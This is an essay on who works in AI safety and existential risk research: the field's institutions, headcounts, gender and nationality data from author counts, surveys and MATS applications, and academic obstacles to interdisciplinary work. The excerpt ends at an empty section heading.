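# Diversity, experience and newcomers in AI safety and existential risk research

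## The field, its institutions and the words used for its people

Existential risk research is the study of catastrophes that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and uncontrollable artificial intelligence. AI safety is the work of preventing harm from AI systems. The two fields developed together and share founders, donors and many researchers. Both are young enough that a handful of institutes, funders and training programmes still strongly influence who joins them. Critics of how these organisations choose people think a narrow, like-minded group will miss dangers that others would see, while defenders say people work faster when they already know and trust one another.

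### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its name. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how severely. Victims of an endurable risk can recover or cope, while a terminal risk kills or permanently cripples them. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. He defined them as risks whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

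Under the second half of that definition, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for instance if civilisation collapsed and could never rebuild. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, however horrible, because people could eventually recover from it.

How much a permanent setback matters depends on what one thinks humanity could have become. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, trace Bostrom's view of that potential to two commitments: a form of utilitarianism on which a larger total of well-being is always better, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Neither has wide support outside the field. Later usage is plainer. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, define existential risk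 as the risk of human extinction or of something judged about as bad, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship. They use the wider term, global catastrophic risk, for the risk of the death of a significant fraction of all humans or a significant worldwide loss of well-being. One can worry about existential risk in this plainer sense without holding any view about posthumans.

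Scientists worried about particular dangers long before anyone studied them together. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, and in the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues warned that soot from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". Existential risk studies is the interdisciplinary academic field that examines such risks together. Its members ask which hazards could be terminal for humanity, how one disaster might set off another, and where effort would do the most good. The literature now grows by about 150 documents a year. Jehn and colleagues grouped its documents by shared references and found ten clusters. AI drew the most attention, followed closely by climate change, and smaller clusters covered topics such as pandemics, governance and food supply after a global disaster. Nuclear war did not form its own cluster.

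### AI safety and its disputed border

AI safety is technical and governance work on preventing harm, especially severe harm, from AI systems. Technical work includes interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and testing models for dangerous abilities. Governance work includes proposals such as licences for developers who train models with very large amounts of computing power.

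Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They use mission statements, overview papers and forum posts to show that in practice many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for work on preventing catastrophe from future systems. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophers and many policy proposals. There is good evidence of how prominent members describe the field, but less of what other members work on from day to day. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm and treats deliberate attacks as a matter of security. By that definition, the International AI Safety Report and similar documents use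 "safety" loosely, for the whole range of risks from advanced AI.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they work with, and who gets to speak as an expert in public debate. A scholar of biased hiring algorithms belongs to the field under a broad definition of AI safety but not a narrow one, so the measured diversity of the field can depend on which definition a census uses.

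AI safety and existential risk studies overlap heavily but not completely. Someone who works on keeping a highly capable AI under human control belongs to both fields. Someone who plans how to feed the world after a volcanic eruption has blocked the sunlight belongs only to existential risk studies. An engineer who stops a medical chatbot from inventing dosages works only in AI safety, because the problem does not threaten civilisation. AI safety has also largely moved out of the universities where existential risk studies became established.

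### The institutions

The oldest of the specialised organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded as the Singularity Institute. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, dates its founding to about 2000; Beard and Torres give 2005. According to Beard and Torres, Yudkowsky belonged to an optimistic movement that wanted to help bring about the "Singularity", a period of technological change so fast that it would permanently transform human life. The institute's focus on the dangers of advanced AI came later. In 2005 Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, at first for three years. According to its closing statement, he brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. The risk scholar Seth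 Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute followed in 2014. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, also mention groups in Kyoto and Freiburg, but most of the well-known institutes are in Britain and the United States.

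Much of the field's money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources. Effective altruists rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and at first they favoured the fight against malaria and other diseases of poverty. Then some of them reasoned that most people who will ever live have yet to be born, so protecting the long-term future might matter more than any present cause. They called this view longtermism. AI ranked high among threats to the future because few people worked on it and the problem looked tractable, so an extra researcher or an extra pound seemed to do more good there than in nuclear security or climate change. Beard and Torres stress that effective altruists did not necessarily think AI the most likely cause of disaster.

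Effective altruists supported the institutes of Bostrom and Yudkowsky and helped to found the centres at Cambridge and Berkeley. Beard and Torres estimate, without citing a survey, that effective altruists made up a large portion of existential risk scholars, maybe a significant majority. The essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes many people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, so a fall in the number who use the name would not show that the field had begun to recruit from other groups.

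Meanwhile, AI safety research was moving out of universities. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) spread the worry about uncontrollable AI and, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. DeepMind and similar companies could offer researchers more computing power and more time for research than a university could. That gap then widened. According to Transformer's article on insularity, training a leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars and required more than 100,000 specialised chips. Researchers who wanted neither a company's constraints nor a university's pace went to non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests leading models. Most such non-profits, including METR, depend on a small circle of donors. Governments got involved later. The United States set up an AI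 Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer names its head of safety as Paul Christiano, who had earlier worked at OpenAI and founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its statement, the institute blamed Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is one party's account, but according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the institute's final report also acknowledged that its staff might have needed to put more effort into university politics and their relations with the faculty. By the time it closed, AI companies, government agencies and non-profits were working on its subjects. Company recruiters, non-profit directors and grant-makers now help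 choose who does this work, alongside academic appointments committees.

### Diversity, experience and seniority

Arguments about who is chosen to work in the field often conflate three kinds of diversity that can vary separately. Demographic diversity is variety in people's gender, ethnicity, age, nationality, class and disability. Disciplinary diversity is variety in their academic and professional training. Diversity of views is variety in their assumptions, methods and conclusions. Ten machine learning researchers from ten countries, half of them women, may all expect the same kind of catastrophe and study it with the same tools.

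The history of existential risk studies gives some mixed evidence on whether variety in people produces variety in views. Beard and Torres divide it into three "waves". Bostrom's transhumanism dominated the first and effective altruism the second. In the third, researchers turned from single triggers, such as an asteroid or a rogue machine, to the weaknesses in food systems, politics and ecosystems that let a shock become a catastrophe. Beard and Torres partly link this last change to the arrival of people from the life and earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy, which suggests that new disciplines brought new views. But they also note that many scholars moved from one wave to the next and might not report any strong change of mind, so some of the variety came from the same people thinking about new things.

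Experience also differs from seniority. Experience is years of skilled work, inside the field or outside it. Seniority is standing within the field, and it brings the power to supervise, hire, fund or set priorities. Neel Nanda gained a great deal of seniority early in his career. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, he was 26, led an AI safety team at Google DeepMind and had mentored fifty junior researchers, seven of whom had gone on to major AI companies. A regulator who took a first job in AI governance after 25 years of licensing nuclear power stations would have much more experience but little seniority. She would know how companies behave when an inspector arrives and how people stop following a safety rule once nobody checks it, but she would have no publications in the field, nobody to supervise and no voice in grant decisions. She would be a newcomer, a word that covers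 anyone in their first years in the field, whether a student or an established professional from elsewhere.

### From entry to influence

People who shape either field usually pass through five steps: deciding to enter, being trained, being hired, being funded and having influence. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the AI safety community recruits members and produces knowledge, opens with an imagined student who takes a common route through several of these steps. The student, a computer science undergraduate in the United States, joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and the future, resolves to work on AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The student notices only later how much influence the same community has gained over industry, universities, the media and policymakers. An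 agronomist in Brazil might know a good deal about food supply after a disaster but would probably meet few of these prompts to enter.

Who enters the field depends first on who hears of it and can picture a career in it. Most recruits come from a feeder field, a discipline or community such as machine learning or effective altruism, so the mix of people in those feeder fields carries over. Many then train through a fellowship, a funded programme of weeks or months in which newcomers do a research project with a mentor, an established researcher who supervises the project and judges its quality. Places are scarce. Transformer reports that the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so who gets in depends heavily on what its selectors see as promise.

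Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that people he already knew were much easier to take on than strangers, whom he had to check from scratch. Favouring acquaintances is sensible for a small team in a hurry, but it puts well-qualified strangers at a disadvantage. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a survey of donors to this work, describes their efforts as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues, so an engineer probably has a better chance of funding than an equally able sociologist. Influence depends partly on seniority and partly on credit, which is recognition through publications, citations and posts. Models of science treat credit as what researchers seek.

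Small differences multiply along such a chain. Suppose two groups of potential recruits are the same size, and members of one pass each of the five steps with probability 0.5 while members of the other pass with probability 0.4. Members of the second group are then about a third as likely to reach the end ((0.4/0.5)⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the first group ends up outnumbering the second by roughly three to one, although no single step is very lopsided. These numbers are made up, and some researchers skip steps or take them out of order, for example by winning a grant before being offered a job. But the example shows why a head count at the top of a field is not enough to identify the step that caused an imbalance.

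A step can also have the opposite effect, if a programme seeks out people whom the earlier steps missed. Field-building is deliberate work to recruit, train and fund people for a research field. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* describes it as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community. Field-builders are mostly people who have already reached the fifth step. They write what undergraduates read, choose the mentors and advise the donors, so they pass on their sense of what good work looks like to the next cohort before it has applied for anything.

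## Who works in the field, as far as it has been counted

Nobody keeps a membership list for existential risk studies or AI safety, so estimates of who works there rely on counting groups such as paper authors, organisations' staff or fellowship applicants. Every such count leaves somebody out. The most careful one covers authors and is part of the review in which Jehn and colleagues sorted the literature on global catastrophic and existential risk into ten clusters.

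### The authors of existential risk research

In July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications, for documents with the phrase "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. The search returned 3,437 documents. Some were unrelated to the subject, because writers also use "existential risk" to mean things like the danger an illness poses to one patient.

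The team also used the grouping by shared references, known as bibliographic coupling, to separate the relevant documents from the rest. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it, so two papers that both cite an obscure report on seaweed farming count as more closely related than two that both cite Bostrom. The team read titles and abstracts and voted to remove the clusters on other topics. That left 1,105 documents, about a third of what the search had returned.

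The team then used a program to guess the authors' genders from their first names. It classified about 75% of them as male. The share was about 85% in the cluster on food security and global resilience, and only the clusters on pandemics and biotechnology came near an even split. None of the ten most published authors is a woman. Jehn and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the shortage of women in the technical sciences from which the field draws, biased professional networks, stereotypes about expertise and a lack of female role models. They take these causes from studies of science in general, and a count of names cannot measure how much each matters in this field.

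A first name is weak evidence of gender. The program has no category for non-binary people, and it works badly on names that do not show gender in writing, such as many Chinese names spelled in Latin letters. The team see no problem in this because they report only totals. Their reasoning would be right if the errors cancelled out. Even if they do not, the 75% would probably change only a little, because so few of the authors work outside rich countries.

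The search terms matter more. Someone who spends a career on famine or influenza and never writes "existential risk" is missing from the data, and Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant literature is much larger than the part they searched. In the pandemics cluster, though, most documents use "existential risk" loosely, for any grave danger. Many of their authors probably work in public health and wouldn't see themselves as part of existential risk studies. This is one of the few clusters with nearly as many women as men, so the share of men among people who would call themselves existential risk researchers is likely to be higher than 75%.

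The all-male top ten is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten people picked at random from a pool that is 25% female would all be men about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). But many of the ten come from the food security cluster, and in a pool that is 15% female the chance rises to about 20%. The ten are also not independent draws, since many of them work or worked at the same four organisations: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Cambridge and Oxford centres, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed people when ordinary farming fails. The list does show that a few people write much of this literature. In the food security cluster and in the one on the field's conceptual foundations, a small group produced most of the documents. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger published more than anyone else.

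Authors in the United States and Britain account for about 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada account for a substantial part of the rest, and few authors work outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The method probably exaggerates this concentration, because a search for two English phrases would be unlikely to find a Brazilian who writes in Portuguese about crop failure after a nuclear war. OpenAlex also records where authors work, not where they come from, so a Kenyan at Cambridge counts as British.

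Some neighbouring fields are nearly as concentrated. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of who does research on bias in AI systems, counted 337 papers (48.7%) with a first author in the United States and 47 with a first author in Britain. Together they make up about 55% of the total, though this count leaves out co-authors. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when every country produces the same number of papers to 1 when one country produces all of them, was 0.78 across 52 countries. Much of the concentration in existential risk studies may therefore simply reflect research funding at English-speaking universities. Jehn and colleagues add that the field has only a handful of specialised institutes, nearly all in two countries, which makes it difficult for researchers elsewhere to start work on the subject.

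### How many people work on AI safety

A catalogue search would miss much of AI safety, since companies and non-profits publish a lot of their work on their own websites. The usual figure for the field's size comes from one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who adds up the staff of organisations. In 2022 the total was about 400. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a discussion on the forum, gives the same writer's 2025 estimate of about 600 people in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, a total of 1,100. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one.

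The 2025 total rests on a list of about 70 technical groups and 45 others, with a guess at how many people in each work on safety. The list may well omit a professor who supervises three students on AI robustness at a university with no safety centre, or a laboratory in Shanghai that rarely publishes in English. The writer suspects that academic work has grown faster than the new organisations, in which case the true number could be much higher. Other errors inflate the total, because only some of the staff at a broad institute work on severe risks.

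By these estimates, the number of people doing technical work rose from about 300 to about 600 in three years, and the number doing non-technical work rose from about 100 to about 500. Part of the rise must come from using a longer list. But many of the people now in the field surely arrived after 2022, so a demographic survey only two or three years old may describe a rather different population.

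Estimates for the AI companies alone are even rougher. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people who focus on making the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

Counting authors instead of staff gives a far larger number. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers both AI safety and AI ethics. The researchers searched conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard false matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and the rest both. If the authors divide roughly as the papers do, some 9,000 people have written or co-written a paper on AI safety, about eight times the staff count. Many of them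 probably work mainly on other things. A percentage for women "in AI safety" could refer to the 1,100 staff or the 9,000 authors, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for both.

### What the surveys asked, and whom

The early surveys paid little attention to demographics. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together several from 2021 and 2022 and sorts respondents by characteristics such as career stage and whether they worked in industry or academia, but not by gender or ethnicity. Even a widely distributed survey can draw heavily on one audience. In the comments, the organiser of a survey that had gone out as widely as possible estimated from the timing of the replies that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

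In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does its own research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most respondents were under 30 and about 40% had spent two years or more in the field. About 55% called themselves progressive to some degree, and four people called themselves conservative. Men and women differed on some points in their opinions about alignment.

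The survey found that 84% of respondents were male and that men outnumbered women nine to one. Both figures can be right only if about 7% of respondents gave another answer or none, since 84% men and 16% women would be a ratio of about five to one. Readers who remember only the "9 to 1" are likely to think the field is 90% male, which is more than the survey found.

Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, an online forum used by much of the AI safety community, so people at AI companies who never read the forum had little chance of taking part. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did reply, but 18% of the sample said that they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, which in a group this young suggests many very small organisations. The results probably give a decent picture of LessWrong's alignment researchers in spring 2024, but they are out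 of date as a description of AI safety in late 2026.

Recruitment can greatly change such figures. For *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in AI and machine learning generally between November 2023 and March 2024. They advertised at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and heavily through affinity groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI, and they warned that minorities would probably be over-represented as a result. Of their 796 complete responses, 239 (30%) came from people who described themselves as men, although they cite an estimate that women make up only 22% of the AI workforce. AE Studio's sample may be skewed the other way, but the data don't show by how much.

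### Applicants to MATS

A fellowship's application records are better evidence, because people have to fill in the form to apply. MATS has published an unusual amount about its own selection. Its analysis (MATS, 2026), dated 10 May 2026 with no named author, covers five cohorts, up to the tenth, which ran in summer 2026. The gender figures begin with the seventh.

The table below uses the counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* An applicant "passes" if the mentors judge them good enough for a place, although MATS had to use a stand-in for that judgement for the seventh and eighth cohorts. The women's share is calculated from the published numbers.

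| Cohort | Applicants whose gender MATS recorded | Women's share of them | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 845 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 700 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 1,373 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women's share of applicants rose in every cohort. Their pass rate was above the men's in two cohorts and below it in the other two. Across all four, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) passed. Seven of the 70 non-binary applicants passed, but the group is too small to conclude much from that. In the tenth cohort MATS moved from separate decisions by each research group to a more central and partly blinded review, and the change made no dramatic difference to the results by gender.

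These are the best demographic data on newcomers to AI safety, but MATS has a gender on record for only 54% to 62% of completed applications, depending on the cohort. If men and women were equally likely to leave the question blank, the missing answers would not bias the figures. If women skipped it more often, their true share would be higher than the table suggests, and their true pass rate could be higher or lower than the published one.

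MATS also tracks degrees. According to the table in its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share then drops to 8% in the tenth cohort, but that cohort's categories add up to only 75%, whereas the earlier ones come to about 100%, so the drop probably comes from a change in the form or from missing answers. The same document concludes that applicants are becoming less formally qualified, but the trend up to the ninth cohort is safer to rely on. Among the fellows admitted in summer 2023, 13% had a PhD and another 10% were studying for one, according to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*.

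The only figure on nationality comes from *Applying to MATS*, a guide for applicants, which puts the share of international fellows at roughly 50%. Unlike a list of university addresses, this figure reflects where people come from. But it doesn't show which countries, so it would be the same whether the international fellows were all British and Canadian or came from India, Kenya and Brazil.

### Traits that nobody has counted

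There is little data on ethnicity. MATS asks applicants about race, but most groups are small, many answers are missing from the ninth cohort, and MATS calls the results hard to interpret. There seem to be no figures on ethnicity for existential risk studies.

No published count of either field seems to cover social class or disability. Researchers can ask about such topics despite their sensitivity. Abdulsalam and colleagues asked about disability, ethnicity, sexual orientation and age in an anonymous questionnaire with a "prefer not to say" option, and 638 of the 796 people who completed it said they had no disability. Someone could soon ask AI safety researchers the same questions.

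The least is known about the people who work on existential risks other than AI. The only data on those who study nuclear war, food supply after a disaster or extreme climate change are their first names and university addresses, so their ages, degrees and earlier careers are unknown. Anecdotes suggest that their disciplines vary a lot, but can't show what share of researchers comes from each.

Surveys also record how long a person has been in the field but not their earlier experience, so a student and a former nuclear inspector who are both in their first year look identical. The field's current statistics therefore can't show whether it has enough experienced people. Nobody has published combinations of traits either, such as the share of women among researchers from outside the rich countries, and with samples of about a hundred the numbers would be too small to use.

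### Compared with whom?

A percentage means little without something to compare it with. A field that is 25% female matches a feeder field that is 25% female, but has half the share of women in a population that is 50% female. People who want the field to look good or bad can choose the comparison that suits them.

Several groups are plausible comparisons. The National (2025), a newspaper, collected figures on women in AI from various studies, including an analysis of nearly 1.6 million AI professionals by the research group Interface. The World Economic Forum (2025) reported LinkedIn's data on people who list AI engineering skills in their profiles. Electronic Specifier's *What price do we pay if women aren't helping to build AI?* gives enrolments in AI courses on the learning platform Coursera. The next table compares these with the two figures that matter most here. Women are 25% of existential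 risk authors (counting everyone the program did not classify as male as female) and 31% of recent MATS applicants. A ratio of 1 means that the field matches the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Women in it | Source | Ratio for existential risk authors | Ratio for MATS applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure-track faculty who research AI | 16% | The National | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Authors at leading AI conferences | 18% | The National | 1.4 | 1.7 |
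| AI professionals worldwide | 22% | The National | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| People with AI engineering skills on LinkedIn, 2025 | 29% | World Economic Forum | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Researchers in all sciences | about 33% | The National | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Enrolments in AI courses on Coursera, 2025 | 36% | Electronic Specifier | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| World population | about 50% | | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The top rows of the table make both groups look better than the profession around them, and the bottom rows make them look poor. The right row depends on the complaint. If someone suspects that the people who select fellows or hire researchers treat women unfairly, the proper comparison is with the candidates they could have chosen. If the complaint is that a small and unrepresentative group makes judgements about dangers that everybody faces, the proper comparison is with the whole population, even if nobody along the way was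 unfair.

The share of women also varies with career stage. It is higher among learners than among professors, and lower still at the top of companies, where The National puts women at under 14% of senior executives in AI. CIO Dive, reporting on LinkedIn data, also describes the gender gap in AI as widest at the leadership level. A fellowship full of recent graduates should therefore have a higher share of women than the 16% among professors. A think tank that wants people with twenty years of machine learning experience has a much smaller and more male pool to recruit from, so comparing it with Coursera would be unfair. On LinkedIn, women made up 23.5% of people with AI engineering skills in 2018 and 29.4% in 2025, so a field whose share of women stayed the same over that period would have fallen behind the pool it recruits from.

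Comparison with a feeder field has a weakness of its own, because the choice of feeder also affects who ends up in the field. A field can match each of its feeders and still be mostly male because of where it recruits. Suppose, for illustration, that a field takes 80% of its people from AI, where 22% are women, and 20% from disciplines where half are. If it treats all candidates alike, about 28% of its people will be women (0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 50 = 27.6). If it drew equally from the two sources, the figure would be 36%, though its selection would be no fairer. The near-even split between men and women among authors on pandemics probably has a similar explanation.

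### How small gaps add up, and why they are hard to see

The five-step example in the previous section assumed a fairly large difference at each step. Smaller differences are more realistic and much harder to detect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for something, 350 of them women, and that selection has three stages. Men pass each stage 50% of the time, and women pass 45% of the time, which is 90% of the men's rate.

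After the first stage, 325 men and about 158 women remain, so women are 33% of the group, down from 35% of applicants. They are 30% after the second stage and 28% after the third, when about 81 men and 32 women are left. These percentages would be the same at any pass rate for men, as long as women passed each stage at 0.9 times that rate. A woman who applies is therefore about 73% (0.9³) as likely as a man to be selected.

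If the organisers audited their own process, they would see 50% of 650 men and 45% of 350 women pass the first stage. That gap of five percentage points is only about one and a half times the standard error, so it would not be statistically significant by the usual test. The test is weaker at the later stages, where the groups are smaller. The organisers could examine each stage in good faith, find no significant difference at any of them, and still end with a noticeably smaller share of women than they started with. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore fairly weak reassurance when the numbers are small, as they nearly always are in this field.

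MATS's records allow a rough check. Over the four cohorts, women's overall chance of passing was 0.95 times men's, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 1.23. That interval assumes that each application is independent, which is not quite true because some people apply more than once. The ratio of 0.73 in the invented example lies just outside it, so a disadvantage that large seems unlikely at MATS, at least among applicants whose gender it knows. A smaller disadvantage or a modest advantage remains quite possible. The check also leaves out women who never heard of the fellowship or decided that it was not for people like them.

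The overall ratio also cannot show whether men and women fare differently at each stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,991 of the tenth cohort's 2,203 applicants passed an automated first screen, 804 reached the mentors' review and 126 received offers, but it does not divide these numbers by gender. An early screen that favoured men and a later review that favoured women could together produce roughly the near-equal pass rates that MATS reports, and anyone trying to fix the process would need to know about both.

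## How academic careers discourage work on existential risk

Many people who could do useful work on existential risk never apply to anything in the field. For academics, one reason is that universities hire and promote people for work that specialists in a single discipline can judge. Research on existential risk is rarely like that, because it deals with events that have never happened and usually needs several disciplines. It also has few journals of its own.

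### A young academic's choice

A crop scientist in Britain who is finishing a doctorate on how wheat grows in shade might want to study how a country could feed itself if soot from burning cities dimmed the sun for several years. For that she would need some climate physics and economics, and she would have to learn how governments ration food. Her easiest next step would be to test more wheat varieties under more conditions instead.

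The philosopher Adrian Currie argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that, along with techniques, science students pick up an unspoken sense of which questions are worth asking and what a respectable answer looks like. This shared sense helps colleagues understand one another, but it makes it harder for them to think of something quite different.

Three or four in every hundred British doctoral students get a permanent university post, according to a 2017 *Nature* editorial cited by Currie. With those odds, few people would choose a topic that makes them harder to hire. A crop science department wants someone who can teach crop science and publish in the journals its members read. According to Currie, the best-regarded journals in a discipline mostly publish papers on its core topics, so interdisciplinary papers tend to appear in less prestigious ones. A leading journal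 could publish a paper on wheat varieties, but a paper on food after a nuclear war would need an editor willing to send it to an agronomist, a climate modeller and an economist, each of whom could check only part of it.

A researcher who wants to study existential risk also needs a grant. Funders usually want applicants to set out explicit goals that the project is likely to meet, which is harder for a question that almost nobody has studied than for a field trial. Her reputation could also suffer, because human extinction is a favourite subject of disaster films and some colleagues might take her less seriously for working on it. The philosopher Huw Price uses the term "reputation trap" for subjects so disreputable that respected scientists can lose their good name by showing even open-minded interest in them.

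She could study wheat until she has a permanent post and then switch. But by then she would probably have students and junior staff whose careers depended on her results. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, whom Currie quotes, points out that the head of a large laboratory who takes a gamble is risking all their futures as well as her own. Fifteen years of wheat research would also make it harder to change field. Fellowships and non-profits offer a way round most of these obstacles, though usually outside the university.

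### What grant applicants lose by crossing disciplines

There is good data on one of these obstacles, the grant application. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The programme covers every discipline from physics to the creative arts, and the data include failed proposals as well as successful ones.

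Every applicant had to describe their project with at least one of 1,238 research codes and state what percentage of the project each code covered. Bromham and colleagues used these answers to score each project with a measure of biodiversity from ecology. A project that joins biology and art scores higher than one that joins biochemistry and genetics, because its fields are further apart, and an even split between fields scores higher than a lopsided one. The score runs from 0 for a project in a single field to 1 for an even mixture of very distant fields.

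More interdisciplinary proposals won grants less often. In the team's fitted equation, the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403s)), where s is the interdisciplinarity score. This gives about 20.5% for a single-field project, 17.4% for one halfway up the scale and 14.7% for one at the top. If the crop scientist submitted three proposals with independent chances at these rates, she would have about a 50% chance of winning at least one grant with single-field projects and 38% with the most interdisciplinary ones.

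The penalty appeared in nearly every research field. It remained after adjustment for the year, the proposal's main field, the type of university and the number of investigators. Larger teams did slightly better than small ones, so unwieldy collaborations don't explain the penalty.

It is less clear why interdisciplinary proposals are funded less often. Gabriele Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, suggests that reviewers from a single discipline may be poorly equipped to judge how a project would combine several. Bromham and colleagues also raise this possibility, but add that interdisciplinary proposals may be weaker on average because it takes time to build a shared language between fields. Their data include no separate measure of quality that could settle the question. Applicants also chose their own field codes, so someone who feared a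 penalty could have listed only one and appeared to be a specialist.

The figures come from one country, are more than a decade old, and describe proposals rather than whole careers. A gap of six percentage points wouldn't keep a determined person out of the field. But they may also have fewer journals to choose from and face a sceptical hiring panel, and not having a grant makes both problems worse.

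### Hot and cold searches

Currie thinks the crop scientist's difficulties all arise because modern science rewards one way of looking for answers and discourages another. He borrows the distinction partly from research on child development. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues found that young children usually solve problems less efficiently than adults but do better when the solution follows an unusual pattern. Designers of learning algorithms face a similar trade-off between exploring new actions and exploiting those that already work.

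The possible answers to a question can be thought of as a landscape in which similar answers lie close together. In a cold search, a researcher works methodically through the answers near the one she expects, while in a hot search she jumps to distant ones. The names come from physics, where molecules with more energy move more erratically. When asked what follows 1, 3, 5, 7, most people try 9, which is a cold search. The answer could also be 11, if the rule is to list 1 followed by the odd primes.

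Currie defines a researcher's creativity as proportional to the likelihood that she will attempt a distant solution, and a community's creativity as proportional to the likelihood that its members will explore a wide range of solutions. Distance depends on the researcher's own prior expectations. A group of bold researchers may explore only a narrow range if nobody keeps a record of what the others tried. A community can also explore a wide range with cautious members if they have very different starting points, which is one reason a field might care about its members' backgrounds even if it could not make any of them more daring.

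Dinosaur research shows how a field can open up to new hypotheses. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into a bird-hipped and a lizard-hipped branch and fitted new fossils into one or the other. In 2017, Baron and colleagues re-examined a wide range of anatomical traits and drew the basic division differently. Critics repeated the analysis and recovered the old tree, but with very weak statistical support. Currie argues that researchers can now pursue hypotheses that the old division had ruled out, though he does not claim that the new tree is right.

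Currie argues that scientists are usually under pressure not to challenge established theory. He draws on Stanford's history of how they lost the freedom to do so. When science became a profession in the nineteenth century, scientists came to depend on their peers' approval. After the Second World War, governments began to fund research through competitive proposals that those same peers reviewed. Very large projects followed, in which many researchers cannot direct their own work until late in their careers. Currie also points to the Matthew effect, the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. This makes it harder for researchers who are young or in poor countries to win notice and funding, although their different starting points might have widened the range of ideas explored.

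Currie's argument is informal. He calls his list of causes speculative, expects exceptions, and wonders whether honours such as the Nobel Prizes encourage bolder work. He also has no measure of how hot or cold any field is. The overall claim is therefore plausible but unproven, although Bromham and colleagues' result supports the part about disciplines.

### Why existential risk might need hot searches

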